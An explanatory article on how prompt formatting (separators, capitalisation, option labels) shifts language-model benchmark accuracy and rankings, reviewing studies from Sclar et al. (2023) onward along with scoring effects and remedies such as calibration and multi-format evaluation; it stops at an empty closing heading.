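# Prompt-format sensitivity in language models and what it means for claims about capability and emergence

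## What a prompt format is and how far it moved scores in the 2023 study

A language model reads a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. Researchers test models by putting questions with known answers into prompts and counting how often the continuation is right. They must also choose whether to put the word "Question" before each question, whether to follow that word with a colon or a dash, whether to label the answer options with letters or numerals, and where to break the lines. The prompt format consists of these field names, separators, option labels and line breaks, along with spacing and capitalization.

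Most of these choices are barely noticeable to a human reader but can strongly affect a language model's output. In *Quantifying Language Models’ Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts and saw accuracy on some tasks move by more than 70 percentage points. They presented the work at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, and it remains the usual reference for the effect.

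### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each an input paired with its correct answer. An item might be a film review with the answer "positive", or a question with four options, one of them correct. Testers often use a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before the item to be answered so that the model can infer the task. A prompt with one solved example is "1-shot", and a prompt with five is "5-shot". The model itself does not change between items, so all it learns about the task comes from the prompt.

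The 2023 study then used two rules to turn the model's output into a score. Both use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text. One rule, probability ranking, selects the most probable of the valid answers. Suppose the valid answers are "positive" and "negative", and the model gives them probabilities of 20% and 5%, with the remaining 75% spread over other words. Probability ranking records "positive", even though the model might well have written something else if left to write freely.

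Exact prefix matching checks whether the model's text begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and line breaks. If the expected answer is "positive", the response "Positive, because the reviewer enjoyed it" passes, but "The review is positive" fails, as does a response with no valid answer. Prefix matching works with any model that returns text, while probability ranking needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies do not always expose.

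Researchers knew before 2023 that few-shot scores were unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that reordering four labelled film reviews in the prompt could move a version of GPT-3 from 54% accuracy, near chance, to 93%. They traced the instability to a bias towards certain answers, such as those near the end of the prompt, and reduced it by measuring the bias on an input with no content ("N/A") and correcting for it. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found the same dependence on order across models of very different sizes. The problem has persisted, and *Order Matters* (2025) reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order.

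There was less evidence on format in the narrow sense. Zhao and colleagues had tried about fifteen formats on one sentiment task, but these differed in wording and style as well as layout. Then in June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan reported on Twitter that an internal model's score on MMLU had jumped by 6 to 10 points when the options read "(A)" instead of "A". MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), it features prominently in evaluations of virtually all language models. The reported jump was as large as many published improvements. Sclar and colleagues cite the tweet as anecdotal evidence, and they set out to measure the effect of format.

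### A grammar of formats

To measure the effect of format alone, the researchers needed many layouts with the same meaning. They wrote a small grammar by hand to generate them and checked that it could reproduce the formatting of more than 100 existing tasks.

Its basic unit is the field. A field has a descriptor (a name such as "Review"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. A casing function may turn the descriptor into capitals, lower case or title case. With d for the descriptor, s for the separator and f for the casing function, a field reads:

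field = f(d) + s + text

A second rule joins fields into a format by placing the same spacing string c between them:

format = field₁ + c + field₂ + c + … + fieldₙ

The spacing string may be a line break, a comma, a double bar or any of about a dozen others. A third rule, for lists of options, adds a choice of numbering (1, A, a, or several kinds of Roman numeral) and a choice of wrapper, so the first option can appear as "(A)", "A.", "[i]" or "<1>".

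Here is a small 1-shot prompt in one format:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The soup came cold.
Answer: negative

Review: They remembered my name.
Answer:
```

And here is the same prompt in another:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

REVIEW - The soup came cold. || ANSWER - negative

REVIEW - They remembered my name. || ANSWER -
```

The two prompts have the same instruction, solved example, item to be answered and correct answer. They differ in the separator, the spacing string and the casing. A change to just one of these elements is an atomic change in the study's terms, so the two prompts are three atomic changes apart.

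Two formats count as equivalent if they are built by the same rules, use the same words as descriptors, and have parts that are equivalent by the same test. Replacing "Review" with "Comment" breaks equivalence because a synonym might change the meaning slightly. Other conditions keep the prompts coherent. Separators that match in the original format must change together, as both colons did above. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of "A or B" in the instruction must change too. Unnatural combinations are also ruled out, such as a line break inside each field when the fields share a line.

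The strictness makes the results harder to dismiss. If an instruction is paraphrased, an objector can always say the new wording was less clear, but that is hard to argue when a dash replaces a colon.

With a set of equivalent formats p₁ to pₙ and a set of test items D, the study defines a model's spread on a task as the gap between its best and worst format:

spread = maxᵢ acc(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ acc(pᵢ, D)

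Here acc is accuracy. If accuracy across ten formats ranges from 48% to 61%, the spread is 13 points, wherever the other eight fall. Spread therefore measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores a tester could get by choosing a format without much thought, but not how likely those scores are.

### How large the spread was

Sclar and colleagues chose 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Each task had 1,000 items. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). For each task they fixed the solved examples and their order, which removed the effect that Zhao and Lu had found. In the main experiment they drew 10 random formats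 per task and scored by probability ranking, with one and with five solved examples.

The median spread, across models and numbers of examples, was 7.5 points. The average was higher, around 10, because a minority of tasks had large spreads. On 20% of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 points in every Falcon setting. On several tasks, it exceeded 70 points.

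Chance can account for part of a small spread. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly under each of ten formats, and its errors were independent, the best and worst formats would still differ by about 5 points on average. In practice, chance contributes less than that because the formats are tested on the same items and many of the errors coincide. A 7-point spread on one task is still weak evidence that the model performs better with one layout than another, but chance cannot explain a spread of 15 points on a fifth of the tasks.

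Ten formats are also a small sample from a large space, and a range can only grow as more formats enter it. The researchers estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. For two of the models they went much further, to 320 formats per task, with a search procedure that concentrates on the likely best and worst formats. The results, in percentage points across the 53 tasks, were these:

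| | LLaMA-2-70B, 1-shot | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | probability ranking | exact prefix matching |
| Median spread | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean spread | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Spread on the most sensitive quarter of tasks | 29.2 or more | 14.8 or more |
| Largest spread | 87.6 | 56.2 |

These columns are not fully comparable because the study scored the two models differently. OpenAI did not expose GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so the researchers scored it by prefix matching. Among the open models, prefix matching gave larger spreads than probability ranking, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, the scoring method widened its spread, and it was the less format-sensitive of the two. The size of the gap is unknown because the study did not score both models by the same method at this scale.

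The study tested the 70-billion-parameter model on 320 formats but used only 10 in the main experiment, so the rise from 7.5 to 17.1 does not show that this model was more sensitive than the smaller models in its family.

The paper's best-known figure, from its abstract, is a 76-point swing with LLaMA-2-13B. That was the largest swing in the main experiment, about ten times the median, and a search over more formats found one of 87.6 points with LLaMA-2-70B. Quoted alone, the 76-point figure exaggerates how unreliable a typical benchmark score is, but the median is still a concern. On half the tasks, changing the format could move a score by about 7 or 8 points or more, which is often the gap between two models in a published comparison.

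In the study, larger models, instruction tuning and more solved examples did little to reduce the spread. It stayed large in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, and in both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. On its most sensitive quarter of tasks, LLaMA-2-70B had a spread of at least 29.2 points with one example and at least 31.0 with five. Its largest spread on any task fell only from 87.6 to 84.1 points.

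However, the instruction-tuning result comes from a single pair of small models. It shows that instruction tuning does not automatically remove the sensitivity, but the Falcon-7B results don't establish whether heavier tuning of a stronger model would.

### Why good formats are hard to predict

The study looked for consistent rules, such as double colons always lowering scores or capitals always raising them, and mostly failed to find any. If such rules existed, testers could learn them, and the problem would be a nuisance at most.

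Its most dramatic case is task280, which asks the model whether the stereotype in a short passage involves gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and another after "answer", and 82.6% with a space in place of each colon. The table shows this pair with four others, all scored by probability ranking. Curly brackets mark the slots for text, and \n marks a line break.

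| Task | Worse format | Better format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| task280 | `passage:{}\n answer:{}` | `passage {}\n answer {}` | 4.3% → 82.6% |
| task317 | `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| task904 | `input:: {} \n output:: {}` | `input::{} \n output::{}` | 41.8% → 61.6% |
| task322 | `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61.4% → 71.4% |
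| task279 | `Passage : {}. Answer : {}` | `PASSAGE : {}. ANSWER : {}` | 37.2% → 44.1% |

Neither spaces nor capitals had a consistent effect across these four rows. Adding a space after the double colon raised accuracy by 56 points on task317, while removing a space from the same place raised it by 20 points on task904. Capitals lowered accuracy on task322 and raised it on task279.

The 4.3% accuracy on task280 is far below the 25% or so that blind guessing would score, since probability ranking always yields one of the four valid answers. To do so much worse, the model must have repeatedly ranked the same sort of wrong answer first. A strong bias towards one rare category would have that effect, and it would resemble the bias towards particular answers that Zhao and colleagues had described in GPT-3. If that is what happened, the colons shifted the model's answers as a whole towards one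 category rather than confusing it about each passage separately. The accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

The researchers picked these pairs because the differences in accuracy are large. To see how common such differences are, they sampled 30 atomic changes on each of the 53 tasks. Under probability ranking, the more forgiving scoring rule, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 24% under exact prefix matching. Most single changes therefore have little effect, but a format contains several such elements, so a tester has several chances to change one that matters.

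They also tested whether any one element predicts accuracy when all the others vary. They ran LLaMA-2-7B with 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks and grouped the results by the choice made for each element, such as which separator was used. They counted two choices as clearly different if the middle half of the accuracies under one did not overlap with the middle half under the other. At least two separators differed this way on 43% of tasks, and at least two numbering styles for the options did on 45%. Capitalisation made a clear difference on only 3% of tasks, and the brackets around option labels made none on any task. Separators and numbering are therefore worth a tester's attention. Capitals and brackets can still matter, as task322 shows and as Aghajanyan had found on MMLU, but their effect depends on the rest of the format.

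This dependence shows up in another experiment. Sclar and colleagues made one atomic change to a format, then another, and measured accuracy before the changes and after each one. A path is monotonic if accuracy rises both times or falls both times. Three different accuracies can come in six orders, two of which are monotonic, so chance alone gives 33.3%. If each format element added or subtracted a fixed number of points regardless of the other elements, the share could approach half. Over 300 paths on each of 24 tasks, the share was 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, about the same as chance.

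The authors conclude that improving a format step by step, keeping each change that helps, is unlikely to work well. That seems right as practical advice. As a description of the models, it needs caution because each accuracy in this experiment came from only 250 items. At that size, differences of two or three points are mostly noise. Most atomic changes have only a small effect on accuracy, and noise by itself would pull the share towards a third.

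### The reach of these results

The study tested models from 2023 or earlier, and several generations have followed. All the prompts contained solved examples, whereas chatbot users normally ask questions without giving any. The tasks had short instructions, short inputs and at most 20 distinct valid answers. Scores also varied widely across formats on ten additional tasks that asked the models to write a short answer, such as a synonym or the sum of two numbers, but these tasks accepted only one correct string per question.

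The choice of formats is open to criticism. Few people would type some of them, such as those with triple colons or the string "<sep>" between fields, and a range over 320 formats reflects the oddest ones if the model handles them badly. The authors concede that people are more likely to use some formats than others, but they report high spreads both with and without the unusual combinations. The pairs in the table support this. For example, "COMMENT:" and "comment:" are both ordinary, yet their scores on task322 were 10 points apart.

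## Whether the cause lies in the model or in the scoring

A change of format can affect a score at several points. The model turns the prompt into an internal state that determines how probable each continuation is, then writes a reply, which a scoring rule marks right or wrong. A new format might make the model choose a different answer. It might also change only the wording of the reply, from "B" to "The answer is B", which a strict rule marks wrong. Either effect could produce spreads as large as those in the 2023 study, but the remedy is a better model in the first case and a better test in the second.

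### What a format changes inside the model

Sclar and colleagues looked for traces of the format inside LLaMA-2-7B. On each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 items in 10 formats and recorded the model's last hidden layer, the list of 4,096 numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next piece of text. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the format from a 100-number summary of that list. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task, whereas guessing would be right 10% of the time.

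Such a trace is not necessarily harmful, since a model has to register the layout to continue a prompt in the same style. But the more easily the classifier could separate the formats using only two numbers, the larger the spread in accuracy tended to be. The correlation was 0.42, and 0.56 with five solved examples in the prompt.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of same-meaning prompts through the layers of 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the two internal states grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They connect this distance to the output with an approximate bound:

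|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, Δh is the difference between the two states, and g measures how steeply log p changes with the state. A large distance therefore allows a large change in the answer's probability but does not guarantee one. The distance is also not scaled to the size of the states, which usually also grows from layer to layer. Their intervention is better evidence, because sensitivity fell when they forced the two states to coincide at a chosen layer.

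A format change can also affect a model internally without changing its answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues masked words in questions given to 50 open models and measured how much each combination of words contributed to the correct answer's score. After a slight change of template, most important contributions reversed direction or changed by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. The contributions changed less in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included solved examples. These factors did little to reduce the spread in accuracy in the 2023 study, but the two studies measured different things.

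Format affects the model itself, but it is harder to establish how much of that effect reaches the answer and how much the scoring adds.

### Replies that the scoring rule cannot read

The 2023 study found larger spreads under exact prefix matching than under probability ranking, which suggests that the scoring rule is a cause. Unlike probability ranking, prefix matching also penalises a model for giving no valid answer, which Sclar and colleagues call degeneration.

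They measured this with the valid-answer rate, the share of outputs that match any allowed answer, right or wrong. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.64 for LLaMA-2-13B to 0.96 for the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B. For the Falcon models, accuracy depended almost entirely on whether a valid answer appeared where the scoring rule checked for one. But these correlations pool tasks as well as formats, so they partly reflect tasks on which a model rarely gave a valid answer in any format. An invalid output may also be either nonsense or a correct answer worded in an unexpected way.

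The scoring rule can even reverse which format looks better. On task280, the format with colons beat the format with spaces under prefix matching, 61.2% to 33.2%, but lost under probability ranking, 4.3% to 82.6%. The paper does not name the model behind either rule's figures, and strictness alone cannot explain the reversal. If a model writes the correct answer 61% of the time, that answer should usually also rank first among the valid ones. Either the figures come from different models, or the ranking used strings that differed slightly from what the model would write, perhaps by a leading space. In both cases, a claim that one format is better is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule and the model.

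Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, examined the valid-answer rate more directly. He tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five "wrappers", templates that leave the question alone but ask for the reply in different forms. One asked for the bare answer and another for JSON, a notation that programs can read. Two asked for named fields, with or without markers around them, and the last asked for reasoning followed by a final answer. Averaged over the tasks, the gaps between the best and worst wrapper were these, in percentage points:

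| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in valid-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The wrapper prohibited markdown, but 85.3% of the model's replies opened with markdown code-block symbols. Only 2.8% of its replies were readable, and 0.7% were correct. Across all models, a valid-answer rate 10 points higher was associated with accuracy about 8 points higher, after controlling for task, model and wrapper.

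Some of this sensitivity comes from the test's design. Mehta capped every reply at 24 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is usually fewer than 24 words. One wrapper asks the model to reason first, so the model may reach the cap before it answers. The wrappers also request different outputs, not just different layouts. Failing to produce JSON on request is a fault in a model whose output feeds another program, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

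### The case that sensitivity is an artifact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates were GPT-4o paraphrases of the original prompts, so they vary in wording as well as layout.

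The researchers scored most of the benchmarks twice. They first used conventional methods, which were probability ranking for the three multiple-choice tests and rules for extracting and comparing answers for two open-ended ones. They then let the models write freely and used an LLM judge, a second language model that is given the question and the correct answer, to check whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under probability ranking ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

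The ranking of the four open models also varied less across templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC-Challenge results.

Results on the mathematics benchmark MATH also support the thesis. The conventional scoring method there was a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). A rule can therefore work as well as a judge if it accepts every form of the right answer.

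However, the multiple-choice comparison changes both how the researchers obtained the answer and how they read it. The model writes a reply for the judge but not under probability ranking, so either change could explain the steadier scores. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, also compared ranking with written replies, but they required each reply to match the expected answer exactly. They tested eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, with formats modelled on those of the 2023 study. For all eight models, scores varied less across formats under probability ranking. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points under ranking and 16 under exact matching.

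Probability ranking looks highly unstable for Gemma in one study and very stable in the other. The prompts may explain the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples, which show the model what form the answer should take, and changed only the layout. Hua and colleagues also varied how the template asked for the answer. If a model is about to begin its answer with "The correct option is", the probabilities it gives to the bare labels at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would name.

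Stable rankings can also hide instability. Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that the correct option only has to stay slightly ahead of the others to rank first, while the text the model would write may change a great deal.

### Answers that flip under a steady average

Hua and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators, and the results limit their thesis. The annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates, and largely agreed with the judge. But the 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On the other questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The researchers read the 73% as a sign that templates matter little.

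The criterion is strict, since one differing answer in twelve breaks the agreement. But guessing among four options would produce full agreement only about 3% of the time, so the models were far from random even on GPQA. The models always wrote the most probable continuation, so sampling noise can't explain the differing answers. The wording or layout changed them, and no scoring rule can remove this effect.

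Averages conceal such flips when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, give a way to measure them. Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt. Here is an invented example:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Row mean | Row variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
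| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% in every format, so the spread is zero. Yet the format decides the outcome on half the questions. The method splits the total variance of the sixteen entries into two parts:

total variance = variance of the row means + mean of the row variances

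0.25 = 0.125 + 0.125

The variance of the row means reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the mean of the row variances reflects how much the result on a single question depends on the prompt. Romanou and colleagues call the second quantity divided by the total variance the brittleness score, which is 50% here.

The researchers applied the method to six multiple-choice benchmarks and 15 kinds of change to the prompt. The prompt accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares cover typos and paraphrases as well as formatting. Guessing also raises the shares, because a model that does not know an answer can easily switch between options. The calculation assumes that the same prompt always gets the same answer. That is true of the open models, which the researchers scored by probability ranking,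 but it is less certain for commercial models that write their answers. Any variation between their runs would count as brittleness.

### How newer models fare

Seleznyov and colleagues ran two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on 10 of their 52 tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same tasks. If each task had 1,000 items, as in the rest of the study, chance could account for much of a spread of 3 or 4 points, but not easily for the 8 to 10 points that the larger models reached on some tasks.

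*Brittlebench* separates kinds of change that many studies combine. The figures below are average drops in accuracy, in points, for prompts without solved examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | −0.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Word-level noise, such as typos and split words | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
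| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase | 0.1 | 5.0 | −1.1 |

Padding is the closest of these to a change of prompt format, and it had almost no effect on the two commercial models. Part of the contrast with Qwen3-32B may come from the scoring, since the commercial models had to write the letter of their answer, while Qwen was scored by ranking probabilities. Still, the near-zero drops are good evidence that the crudest kind of format sensitivity had faded in leading models by late 2025. The test did not cover changes to separators or option numbering, which mattered most in the 2023 study.

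Unlike a pure formatting change, a typo can damage a name or technical term that the question depends on, and it may slow a human reader too. The word-level group also includes extra spaces between words, which are pure formatting, so its average does not isolate the losses from typos.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses might be smaller at a higher setting. They did test written reasoning with Claude Opus 4.5. It made the model more accurate, but the average loss under three kinds of word-level noise fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

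A low score from one prompt can badly understate what even a recent model can do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, using the benchmark's standard few-shot prompts, which include solved examples. On five of six randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored above 87%. Without the examples, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% on one task where it had done badly. Removing examples changes the content of a prompt as well as its layout, so this is not format sensitivity in the narrow sense.

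### What reduces the sensitivity, and at what cost

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on the same tasks. The most effective for small models was batch calibration, a relative of the correction that Zhao and colleagues had applied to GPT-3. It takes the log probability of each answer y to an item x and subtracts the average for that answer over a batch of items:

corrected score(y, x) = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x′) over the batch

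If one format makes a model lean towards "negative" on every film review, the average for "negative" will be high, and subtracting it removes the lean. Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread for six. These results suggest that a format often shifts all of a model's answers in one direction, as may have happened on task280, and that scoring errors do not fully explain the spread.

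Batch calibration adds almost no computation, but it needs the model's probabilities and a fixed list of answers. It also assumes that the answers occur about equally often. When the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the items, its performance fell more than that of any other method they tested, because it corrected a preference that was now justified.

For models that return only text, a tester can ask each question in several formats and take the majority answer. This lowered the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy almost unchanged. Each added format requires another run of the model. Averaging the probabilities from several formats takes as many runs and worked less well on the small models, where one bad format could lower the whole average.

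Training could in principle remove format sensitivity from the model itself, but the results so far are modest. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in many formats using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose considerably, but its spread across formats shrank significantly in only one of the eight models.

Sadrieh offers a possible reason. When a model trains on several phrasings of the same example, each phrasing produces its own adjustment to the model's weights. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth. For each weight, he instead kept only the adjustments in the majority direction. This roughly halved the variation in scores on individual examples for two models of 1 billion parameters or fewer, though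 it lowered accuracy somewhat for one of them. The advantage disappeared in two 8-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA. The more consistent model could also be consistently wrong. Among six difficult examples that Sadrieh inspected by hand, it gave the same answer under every template on four, but one of those answers was wrong.

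## Comparing models on one prompt and on many

Published comparisons usually give every model the same prompt. This looks fair, but format sensitivity can make it unfair. To see how, split the accuracy of model M under format p into three parts:

acc(M, p) = a(M) + b(p) + c(M, p)

Here a(M) is the model's average accuracy over all formats, b(p) is the amount by which format p raises or lowers every model's accuracy, and c(M, p) is the format's particular effect on this model. When models M and N take a test in the same format, b(p) cancels out:

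acc(M, p) − acc(N, p) = [a(M) − a(N)] + [c(M, p) − c(N, p)]

If formats helped or hurt all models equally, c would be zero, and one fixed format would rank the models correctly even if each had a spread of 50 points. A large spread alone therefore does not make a comparison unfair. The comparison becomes unfair when a format suits one model better than another, because the second bracket then inflates or shrinks the lead.

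### How often a new format reverses the order

Sclar and colleagues checked whether the better of two formats for one model was also better for another. It was in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Chance would give 50%. Noise accounts for some of the disagreement, since many formats differ by a point or less and their order is then nearly random. Still, a format's performance on one model is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

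They also measured how often two models swapped places when the format changed. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14.1% probability that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the probability was 14.0%. Both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions in 76% of the reversals between the two larger models and 47% of those between the two smaller ones.

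Two contradictory results can both be significant because of what the test asks. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, only M is right on 130 and only N is right on 90. M leads by 4 points, and the test gives

z = (130 − 90) / √(130 + 90) ≈ 2.7

If the models were equally good in this format, a lead of this size in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. In another format the two counts could be reversed, which would be equally strong evidence for N. Each test correctly indicates which model would probably win on new questions in the same format, but doesn't measure how the models would compare in a new format.

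More questions do not solve this. If a tester uses F formats and N questions, the uncertainty in the measured lead is roughly

variance of the lead ≈ V_format / F + V_question / N

where V_format measures how much the lead changes between formats and V_question how much it changes between questions. With one format, the first term stays the same however large N becomes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about the choice of prompt, judge and sampling settings, and concludes that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow.

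One remedy is to treat prompts as the units of the test, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does in one of its analyses. The tester measures the lead in each of several formats and tests whether the average lead differs from zero. Suppose M leads N by 3 points on average over ten formats, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, so the average lead is just significant at the 5% level. But if the leads follow a bell curve, a tester who picked one format at random would find N ahead about 23% of the time.

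### When a lead survives a change of prompt

The largest study of rankings varied the wording of instructions, not just their format. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million model answers in all. For 25 of the tasks they had a language model write paraphrases of the instruction, which they checked by hand, leaving roughly 175 to 240 per task. They measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with Kendall's W:

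W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the instructions, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another.

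That example is extreme because the researchers chose the two instructions whose rankings agreed least. Each accuracy also came from only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, and this noise lowers W as well. But some of their cases involve only a change in punctuation. In one rhyming question, replacing a comma with a dash reversed the ranking of two OpenAI models, raising text-davinci-002 from 6% to 73% and its successor text-davinci-003 from 17% to 60%.

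Rankings of more recent models look steadier. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded the test items themselves and ran 23 models on the original and new versions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Some of the drop from synonyms may come from damaged questions. In the paper's example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", a technical term in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities".

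The order of the models hardly moved on MMLU. The study compares rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of model pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2. There are 253 pairs among 23 models, so the figures translate as follows:

| Benchmark | Change | τ | Pairs that swap, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | synonyms | 0.98 | 3 |
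| MMLU | sentence structure | 0.99 | 1 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | synonyms | 0.93 | 9 |
| SQuAD | sentence structure | 0.87 | 16 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases) | synonyms | 0.89 | 14 |
| AMEGA | sentence structure | 0.87 | 16 |

On the more complex tasks, where Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle, some models did swap places, but more than 90% of pairs kept their order. Models with similar scores swap most easily. MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, whereas on one of the SQuAD measures eight models in the middle of the table were within one point of each other. A model in such a group can drop several places without much change in its score.

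Averaging over many subjects also makes a ranking more stable. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, varying the format as the 2023 study did. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the best average over the 57 subjects under every template. Within single subjects, however, most models had an average spread of around 10 points across templates. A subject has only about 250 questions, so much of that spread may come from a few questions that a template helps or hurts. Sadrieh found the same pattern in his models. The interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. Such effects tend to cancel out over thousands of questions.

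Rankings from narrower tests are more sensitive to prompt format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) ranked seven visual question-answering models under 48 formats. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranged from the top to near the bottom, though rankings on another were fairly stable. In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

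If M leads N in one format by more than the sum of their spreads, no format in the tested set can reverse the lead, because each model's score can change by at most its own spread. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the lead would have to exceed 7.7 points, the sum of the average spreads that Seleznyov and colleagues found. This threshold is higher than necessary when the two models' scores rise and fall together, so it is better to measure the lead in each format.

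Hua and colleagues found that an LLM judge can make rankings more stable by accepting differently worded answers, but the judge's own prompt can also affect the rankings. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score four models of similar ability using 100 different judging prompts, and the ranking changed under 36% of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports low agreement between a judge's verdicts when its instructions are paraphrased.

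### What to report instead of one score

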